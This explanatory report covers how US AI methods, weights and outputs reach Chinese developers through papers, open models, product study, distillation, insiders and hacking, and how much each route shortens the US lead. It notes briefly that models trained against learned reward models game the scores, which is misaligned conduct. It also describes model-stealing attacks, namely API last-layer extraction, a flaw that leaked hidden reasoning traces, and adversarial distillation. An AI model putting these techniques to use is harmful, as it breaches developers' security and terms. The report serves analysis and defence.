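# How US AI technology reaches Chinese developers, and how quickly that erodes the US lead

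## What makes up a frontier AI system, and by which routes can it reach China?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A few US companies build most of them, and a larger group of Chinese companies follows close behind. The Chinese companies do a good deal of original research, but they also draw on American work. They read what US laboratories publish, download models that US companies give away, study US products on sale and hire people who have worked on those products. US companies and agencies accuse some Chinese companies of going well beyond what the law or the terms of service allow.

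How much these transfers shorten the US lead depends on what Chinese developers obtain. A research idea, a data set and a finished model help a rival in different ways, and each does little for a company that lacks the computers to use it.

### The companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as AI developers, while Google and Meta were large technology companies first. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies competing for the top position.

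China has more developers, and their origins are more varied. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.AI, also called Zhipu AI, is an offshoot of Tsinghua University. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group, and Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun are younger specialist firms. These six recur in the dispute over copying because three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused them together in a September 2026 advisory, which Defense One covered in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Dozens of other Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, also have their own models.

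American frontier companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the models private, while Chinese companies more often let anyone download theirs. These practices can change. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that Meta was backing away from open releases and that Alibaba was leaning the same way.

### What each part is worth to a rival

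A language model is a very large calculation that turns a text into a continuation of that text. Its weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, adjusting the weights a little at each step. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and act. Developers run the finished model in data centres and sell access to it.

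The weights are the most complete thing a rival could obtain. Toner (2026) estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who has that file can run and modify the model without the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, found that they would also need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the calculations that use the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the file. RAND estimated that running models of that time cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Serving millions of customers at that price still takes a great many chips.

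An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. RAND points out that once a company has released a model this way, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value.

Research ideas are almost the opposite, because they give a new owner nothing to run at first but can improve every model it trains afterwards. They include model designs, training recipes and tricks for running models cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The report's example of such an idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training. A company that had learned of the method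 before its publication could have made each of its own models much more usable, but only if it had chips, data and capable engineers. A recipient without them could at best fill a narrow gap in its own work or sell the idea to someone better equipped.

Ideas are also very hard to keep secret. Some of the most valuable ones can be stated in a sentence or two. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but a single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it.

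Training data includes collections of trillions of words, much of them from the internet, and smaller sets of human-written examples and of ratings that compare one answer with another. Increasingly, it also includes practice environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program or a software project with a known bug. Each task in it consists of an instruction and a grader, usually an automatic test, that scores the model's attempts. Training then reinforces whatever led to the better scores.

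Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade and heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. A rival that obtained a good collection would save that money and, probably more important, the labour of checking that models cannot cheat the graders. It would still have to pay for the computing used in training, which one estimate quoted by Barber and Denain puts at about $2,400 per task, more than most tasks cost to make. A model also learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. A much weaker model may therefore learn very little from tasks pitched at the best US model.

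Code and infrastructure turn an idea into a working system. A full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to steal or reinvent than an idea. With the code, a rival's engineers could skip much trial and error, though they would have to adapt it wherever their own chips and networks differ. Chip designs, however, are in Toner's view of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

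A model's outputs are the only part of the system that a company deliberately gives to outsiders. Business customers usually get them through an API, which lets them send requests to a model and receive answers without having its weights. A single answer is little use to a competitor, but millions of them can serve as a training set. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The competitor needs a reasonably strong model to start from. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but Toner stresses that it cannot capture the whole of the teacher model.

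Hiring experienced researchers is another way to acquire know-how, because they know how the published method differs from the one that works and which attempts failed. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so a well-informed recruit could in principle spare a new employer many of them. But MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that borrowed knowledge has not removed the need to experiment.

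Every part of a frontier AI system requires computing power to use, and computing power is where Chinese companies are weakest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would have to carry out its own training run while the rival kept advancing. Epoch AI assumes three months for that run as an illustration. Finished weights need the least computing power of all the parts, because running a model takes far less than creating one.

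### Six routes

The table sets out the ways in which these parts can travel, with their standing under US law.

| Route | What it carries | What the recipient still needs | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Research ideas, sometimes with code or data | Computing power, engineers, usually more data | Lawful |
| Open weights | A complete trained model and some of the ideas behind it | Computing power to run it or train it further | Lawful within the licence |
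| Study of products | Proof that something is possible, and clues to the method | Research to work out the rest, then a training run | Generally lawful, though terms of use may restrict it |
| Distillation | Outputs in bulk, as training data | A capable model to train, and computing power | Lawful with permission; otherwise usually a breach of contract, and possibly a crime if the user evades access blocks |
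| Insiders and recruitment | Ideas, experience, code, documents; in principle weights | Computing power and a team that can use the material | Hiring is lawful; stealing trade secrets is a crime |
| Hacking | Anything on a company's systems, including weights | For weights, computing power to run them; for the rest, the means to build a model | A crime |

Developers can combine the routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that post-training methods are cheap compared with pretraining. A small team that learns such a method can therefore apply it to an open-weight model and skip pretraining, the most expensive stage.

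The law is clearest at the two ends of the table, where reading a paper is lawful and breaking into a server is illegal. Studying a product is near the lawful end because US trade secret law exempts reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it functions. Guan argues in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that this exemption also weakens any trade secret claim against distillers. Recruitment is harder to judge because researchers may take general skills to a new job but not their old employer's secrets. When a secret is only one sentence long, an outsider can hardly tell which of these a researcher has taken.

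Lawyers disagree most about distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the legal claims an AI company could bring. Copyright is of little help because an AI system cannot be an author and distillation does not copy the company's code. Patents fit poorly because distillation does not itself use a patented method. A trade secret claim must overcome the fact that anyone with an account can see the outputs. The remaining claim is breach of contract. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on outputs, and large-scale distillation often breaks those terms. Such a breach is not normally an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but that could change if a company cuts a customer off and the customer returns under false names or through intermediaries.

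Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* makes the opposing argument that a distiller extracts what the company chose not to release, namely abilities that cost billions of dollars to develop and that customers may use only through a controlled interface. Under current law, Sokhansanj's argument is stronger, at least where the distiller receives only what an ordinary customer would. Congress has not settled the matter. In October 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a newly proposed bill, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged lawmakers to pass an earlier one, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

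### Why people count the lead in months

A lead is better measured in time than in test scores. Scores from different tests are not comparable, and many tests have a ceiling, so five points near the top may represent more progress than twenty in the middle. Time gives a common unit, and it is also more useful to governments and companies, which want to know how long one side will have an ability that the other lacks.

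A lead in AI is best measured in months because the field moves so fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add a roughly threefold gain each year. Together, these make "effective" computing power grow about fifteenfold a year, doubling about every three months. A lead of a few months would be trivial in most industries, but in AI it can mean a visibly better product.

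*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, which can be measured, though only roughly. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Estimating it requires a forecast that depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and methods.

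The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only when the follower takes as long to cover the gap as the leader did. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader gains 20 points a year on some scale of ability, the follower gains 10, and the follower is 5 points behind. The leader was at the follower's present level three months ago, so the backward-looking lag is three months. The follower needs six months to gain 5 points, so the forward-looking lag is six months. If the follower were improving faster than the leader, the forward-looking lag would be shorter than the backward-looking one. Two people can therefore correctly quote very different lags for the same pair of models.

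The lag is also hard to measure. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. Analysts have to compare it with the nearest US model above or below it, or fit a smooth trend through all the releases. The lag varies by subject too, since a model can match the frontier in programming but trail it in mathematics.

The parts of a frontier system affect these lags differently. Stolen weights of the newest US model would cut the backward-looking lag to almost nothing as soon as the thief got them running. The lag would then grow again with each US release, unless the thief could also train a successor. A research idea has no immediate effect, but it can speed up the follower's progress for years. Whether it closes the gap depends on whether US laboratories have it too. They also read Chinese papers, and Epoch AI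 argues that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged.

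## What do Chinese developers learn from US publications, open models and released products?

Chinese developers learned the basic design of language models from public papers, most of them by researchers at Google and OpenAI. Those companies now publish much less about how they build their best models, so Chinese developers must work out more for themselves, helped by what users can see of American products. They publish a good deal of what they find.

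### Methods in print

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation is attention, in which the model weighs the earlier words of a text to predict the next one. In the same year another Google team showed how to use mixture-of-experts layers in large language models. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A model can therefore have far more weights than it uses for any one token, which suits a company short of chips. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token.

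Later, in 2022, Google researchers found that models solve harder problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces the simplest version, the instruction to "think step by step", to a May 2022 paper by researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google, so the technique's roots are not purely American.

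Learning from human feedback is the easiest technique to trace into a Chinese model, because DeepSeek cites its sources. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. That year OpenAI also published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general algorithm for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. In 2022 OpenAI combined the two methods to train language models. It first trained a model to imitate human-written answers. It then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used PPO to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

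DeepSeek adopted this recipe and changed it. In February 2024 it published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a substitute for PPO that needs less computation. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that uses GRPO throughout its reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites all three American papers and describes reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness much like OpenAI's. For helpfulness, however, DeepSeek replaced the human judges with its own V3 model. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict.

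Multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once instead of one, gives some indication of how quickly DeepSeek learns from US research. Meta researchers published the technique in April 2024, and V3 used a modified version eight months later, a period that included the training run. This is one case, and a favourable one, because the technique was easy to describe and DeepSeek was about to train a large model anyway. The seven and a half years from the 2017 papers to R1 are a less useful measure, because DeepSeek has existed only since 2023.

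### Llama in Chinese hands

Papers leave out much that a programmer needs. Open weights supply some of it, because the files show every dimension of a working design. Meta's Llama models were the main American source of open weights. Meta gave researchers the original LLaMA in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

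The start-up 01.AI used Llama's design but not its weights. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business, founded the company in 2023, and it released its Yi-34B model that November. Outside developers soon noticed that Yi's architecture was the same as Llama's apart from the names of two components. 01.AI acknowledged the borrowing, restored the original names, and said it had trained the weights from scratch. Many companies reuse the Llama design, partly because software written for Llama will then run their models too. Reusing it saved 01.AI design work and some risk, but the company still had to pay for training.

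Researchers linked to the Chinese military also used Llama's weights. China Brief's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work and military questions whose developers included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, a leading People's Liberation Army research institute. They started from a Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military conversations, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

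Such adaptation takes little computing power. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added alongside them. China Brief found Chinese security researchers using it to teach Llama military terms.

ChatBIT's developers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on two standard scores and on sample questions, including one about the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described wrongly. The two scores, BLEU and ROUGE, mostly measure the overlap between a model's wording and a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of usefulness to an intelligence officer. The base model was also old. China Brief calls it Llama 2, but the paper and training set it refers to are those of the original LLaMA, released in February 2023. GZERO Media pointed out that Meta had already released Llama 3.2 when Reuters reported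 on ChatBIT in November 2024.

China Brief lists other projects of this kind. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and in simulation their system's reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. A team at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises, and police in Yueqing, in Zhejiang province, studied using Llama to sort incident reports. Llama's licence forbids military use, but that did not prevent the defence work. None of these research papers shows a system in service. They do show that the Chinese military could get the weights and knew how to use them, as was to be expected once the files were public.

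Llama matters much less in China now, because Chinese companies release strong open models of their own. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for papers whose authors had used a language model in their research. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 37.1 per cent of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model and 15.0 per cent used any other open-weight model, after statistical adjustment. Llama's share of single-family papers worldwide fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in 2026. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, had 0.7 per cent.

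The older dependence ended gradually. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published several small models trained on R1's outputs, including two built on Llama.

### What a product gives away: o1 and R1

A company can reveal a great deal to its rivals by launching a product, even if it keeps the model's weights and methods secret. The clearest case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

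| Date | Event | Distance from o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning | 7 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases an early version, o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of its own reasoning model online | 10 weeks after |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the base for R1 | 15 weeks after |
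| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a description of the method | 19 weeks after |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, described what the company had done in fair detail but explained almost nothing about how. It disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12 per cent of the problems, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training and as it let the model think for longer. OpenAI also printed complete chains of thought for a few problems, which showed the model identifying a mistake and trying another approach.

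OpenAI did not describe the reward, the training problems or the algorithm. It showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning but withheld the raw version, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

DeepSeek thus knew that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and roughly what the result looked like, but it still had to decide what to reward. Many outsiders suspected that o1 relied on an elaborate method, such as a search through branching lines of reasoning or a reward model that graded every step. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried both and abandoned them. They settled on simple rules that an ordinary program could apply. In mathematics the program compared the final answer with the known one, and in coding it ran the model's code against tests. They also rewarded answers in the right format. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model trained against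 one for a long time finds ways to score well without solving the problem.

DeepSeek already had the algorithm. For each question GRPO samples a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and judges each against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. Removing that network saves a lot of memory and computing power.

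The boldest choice was to begin reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME over 10,400 training steps and more than five million attempted answers. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to return to earlier steps and check its work without being shown how.

But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this with a few thousand readable examples and several more rounds of training. After training on the examples, the model's AIME score dropped to 59.0 per cent, but the later rounds raised it to 79.8 per cent in the finished R1.

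By the companies' own figures, R1 performed about as well as o1 in competition mathematics. It trailed on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.5 per cent against o1's 77.3. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December.

Knowing that o1 worked may have helped DeepSeek a great deal, because a second Chinese company produced a similar model at the same time. On the day of R1's release, Moonshot AI published a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. Labenz, in *Emergency Pod*, recalls the two papers appearing a few hours apart. Moonshot reported 77.5 per cent on AIME and, like DeepSeek, did not use search or step-by-step grading. The two companies arrived at similar recipes within nineteen weeks of o1, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

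According to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, some people in the Chinese industry think a follower needs about a tenth of an explorer's resources, because an explorer has to train many models that lead nowhere. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, describe the private meeting where they said this, which the investment firm Shixiang held for dozens of researchers, investors and insiders six days after R1's release. The Geopolitechs account adds that participants thought it was easier to catch up in reasoning than in long texts or images, since the architecture had hardly changed. Nobody at the meeting seems to have measured the factor of ten, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Before September 2024, a company that used scarce chips to train models to reason might have gained nothing. OpenAI's graphs removed much of that risk and gave companies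 a reason to continue a training run that began slowly.

But DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It had been doing reinforcement learning on mathematics for months before o1, so it might eventually have reached something like R1 without OpenAI's example. A company with no strong base model could have read the same announcement and done little with it. The nineteen weeks also understate OpenAI's lead, because they start from o1's announcement and OpenAI must have had the method working some time before that. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have saved DeepSeek more time. The case suggests only that hiding a method's details protects it for a few months when the method is cheap to try and a rival already has a strong base model and relevant experience.

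### How much of a model its API reveals

OpenAI could keep o1's method secret because an API returns a model's answers and reveals almost nothing about how the model works. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that some APIs nonetheless revealed enough to reconstruct a model's last layer. This layer converts an internal state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Some APIs let customers see or adjust a few of these scores. Because all the scores are calculated from the same shorter list, they follow a pattern. From enough of them, the team could calculate the length of the list and then the layer itself, apart from some unavoidable ambiguity.

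Researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they determined only the length of the list of numbers that feeds into that layer, which is a rough guide to a model's size. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission for the extraction, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the technique harder to use.

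This would have been of little use to a competitor. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, which has 65 billion weights, the corresponding layer holds about 262 million, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Nobody can run a model on its last layer alone, and the layer contains nothing about the training method. Older techniques that recover whole networks work only on much smaller and simpler ones. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the approach and also examines the layer before the last, but it still mainly concerns the end of the model. A rival who wants a model's abilities will learn far more from its ordinary answers than from its last layer.

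### Has secrecy lengthened the lag?

US companies have been disclosing less about how they build their models since at least March 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 that month left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used, the data and the training method. Google's paper on PaLM 2 gave similarly little detail. Carlini and colleagues note that companies usually justify this secrecy by citing competition and safety. US frontier companies now tend to publish test scores and a safety report when they launch a model, but not the details of how they built it.

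Google DeepMind went further and restricted research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

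No one has directly measured whether this secrecy has slowed Chinese developers. The overall lag between US and Chinese models cannot settle the question, because chip controls, spending and Chinese research all changed over the same years. Evidence from the two best-known secrets, OpenAI's methods for GPT-4 and o1, is mixed. DeepSeek presented V3 as a rival to GPT-4 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out, although other Chinese companies had made similar claims earlier. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 by four months. The difference was mainly in the cost of catching up, since GPT-4 needed an enormous training run, while o1's method could be added to an existing model. Secrecy may also have mattered more for GPT-4, because a model's answers give few clues about its training data.

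Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the need for computing power every eight months. At that rate, a follower who received none of the new ideas for six months would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as one who received them all. That is a rough upper limit on the embargo's effect. The true effect must be much smaller, because DeepMind produces only some of the ideas and delays only some of its papers, and Chinese researchers find some ideas independently. Even a factor of 1.7 is small beside Anthropic's tenfold advantage in computing power over MiniMax and Z.AI.

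DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) covers a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which Liang named computing power as what keeps Chinese laboratories from catching up. This is not decisive, because a founder would naturally tell investors about a problem that money can solve. Still, it would be a strange thing to tell them if missing papers were the main obstacle.

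Restricting publication may also make it harder to keep researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks where researchers work. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki links part of the decline to the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff also cited rivals' pay offers, low morale and a turn towards commercial work, so the share due to the rules is unclear. Of those who left in the latest year, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, presumably taking with them much of what the embargo was meant to keep from competitors.

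The argument that publishing less research has lengthened the US lead is therefore weak. Withholding research may delay the spread of particular techniques by a few months, especially those that can't be detected by examining a product.

### The flow back to the United States

Americans now learn from Chinese papers as well. DeepSeek published R1's algorithm, GRPO, along with its reward rules and many of its training settings, and released the weights, so anyone with enough chips could try the method. American laboratories did so, including the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, which used GRPO within weeks to train its largest OLMo 2 model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they borrow, so it is unknown whether they adopted anything from DeepSeek.

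Alibaba's researchers have been similarly open. According to AI World, researchers from its Qwen team led work on gated attention, which adds an adjustable filter after the transformer's attention step. The work won a best paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and the selection committee wrote that the technique consistently improves large language models. The researchers released their code, and Alibaba uses the technique in its Qwen3-Next models.

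China is well ahead in volume of research at some conferences. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports an analysis of the papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. Mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the contributions from the top 50 institutions, and Chinese universities took the first four places. This is weak evidence about the frontier, because the most valuable American work there no longer appears at conferences. But an American company that ignored Chinese research would miss much of the published work.

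Chinese models have also spread through American research, but estimates of how far depend on what is counted. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that US and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly comparable rates, and that US companies' papers refer to them regularly. Dunivin looked at papers relying on one model family and found that those with no visible link to China used a Chinese open model 9.2 per cent of the time, a quarter of the rate among papers from Chinese institutions. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues counted engagement of all kinds, while Dunivin tried to separate real use from mere mention and compared China with the rest of the world. In papers that used several families, Qwen was almost as common in 2026 as OpenAI's GPT models, at 62.1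 per cent against 64.6. AI researchers comparing models therefore usually include Qwen, but scientists outside China who need only one model are much less likely to choose it.

Commercial use of Chinese models is harder to see. Jin and colleagues searched US patents and found frequent references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that lawyers and compliance departments remove the Chinese names and that actual use is higher. Some companies are open about their use. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

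All of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source development at the World AI Conference in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questioned whether that commitment would hold and considered full nationalisation of the industry as one possible future.

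## How does distillation copy a model's abilities through its public interface?

Developers often distil their own models. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper and faster Gemini Flash series. A rival who distils without permission uses much the same technique with less information, because an API customer sees only the model's text and can't examine its internal workings as the owner can.

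### From probabilities to text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described the original form of distillation. They worked at Google and wanted to compress large image and speech recognition models into small ones. A recognition model gives every possible label a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

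Suppose a teacher model looks at a handwritten 2 and gives "2" a score of 10, "3" a score of 4 and "7" a score of 1. It converts these scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. At that temperature, the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent, so a student model trained on them learns little except that the picture shows a 2. At a temperature of 5, they are 68, 21 and 11 per cent. The student then also learns that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, which helps it with digits it has not seen.

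The student then trains to minimise a weighted average of two terms:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + w × H(correct label, student at T = 1)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the target probabilities p. The factor T² compensates for the first term's weaker influence on the student's weights at high temperatures. Hinton and his co-authors generally got the best results with a small w, so the student learned mostly from the teacher and only a little from the correct labels. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities.

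A customer of a language model can't use this method, because computing the loss requires the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step of the text, and the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. A text-only API returns just the token that the model picked at each step. Some APIs also disclose scores, but only for a few tokens.

A rival therefore treats the teacher's text as the correct answer. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, call this sequence-level distillation and describe it as common practice. The developer sends the teacher a prompt x, records the answer y, and trains the student to minimise

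loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If the student gave that token a probability of 50 per cent, it adds 0.69 to the loss. If the student gave it 1 per cent, it adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher's text surprised it. The calculation is the same as in ordinary training on human writing, so any competent AI company already has the software for it.

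Text carries less information per token than probabilities. Suppose a teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60 per cent of the time, "therefore" 30 per cent and "but" 10 per cent. The 2015 method gives the student all three numbers at once, while a text answer gives it only one word. Over many answers, the words appear in those proportions, so the student can approach the same result with much more data.

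The choice of prompts matters as much as the training. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. A company whose model is weak at repairing software, for example, can collect only answers about software repair.

### Judges and recorded sessions

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe developers who have a US model rank answers, which gives them preference data for reinforcement learning. OpenAI paid people to do this kind of ranking in 2022. Developers also have the stronger model clean and score their existing training data, which would otherwise be slow and expensive.

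Alternatively, the teacher can supply the reward during reinforcement learning by scoring the student's answers. A score contains far less information than a complete answer, but it concerns mistakes the student actually makes. Scoring is particularly useful for essays, advice and other work that no simple program can check. *Adversarial Distillation*, a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes more elaborate versions. In one, the teacher explains its marking criteria or criticises a chain of reasoning. In another, a third model learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

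Developers can also train the student on recordings of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent might open a file, change a line of code, run a test, read the error message and try again. A recording contains each action and its result. The student trains to predict the actions, and developers usually leave the results out of the loss because the student doesn't need to learn to produce error messages. The Forum's briefing describes the aim as transferring "full-task solving behavior". Even if a company hides its model's reasoning between actions, it can't hide the actions that run on a customer's own computer.

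### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The loss above explains why traces are useful to a distiller. The answer to an AIME problem, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student trained only on the problem and that number has to get from one to the other in a single step, and may do little more than memorise. A trace breaks that step into thousands of smaller ones, most of which the student can almost predict already. It also includes the teacher's checks and abandoned approaches, which a polished answer leaves out.

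*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) shows that training on a stronger model's answers alone can make a student model worse. After this training, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent. The Qwen model seems to have had a lot of practice for that test, so the fall may be unusually steep.

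OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give customers summaries instead of raw reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) explains that extracting the hidden text can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Traces may also repeat passwords or private information that the model has read, which is another reason to hide them. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) disclosed that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's API, since fixed, that exposed raw traces. Xint did not report training a model on them, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026).

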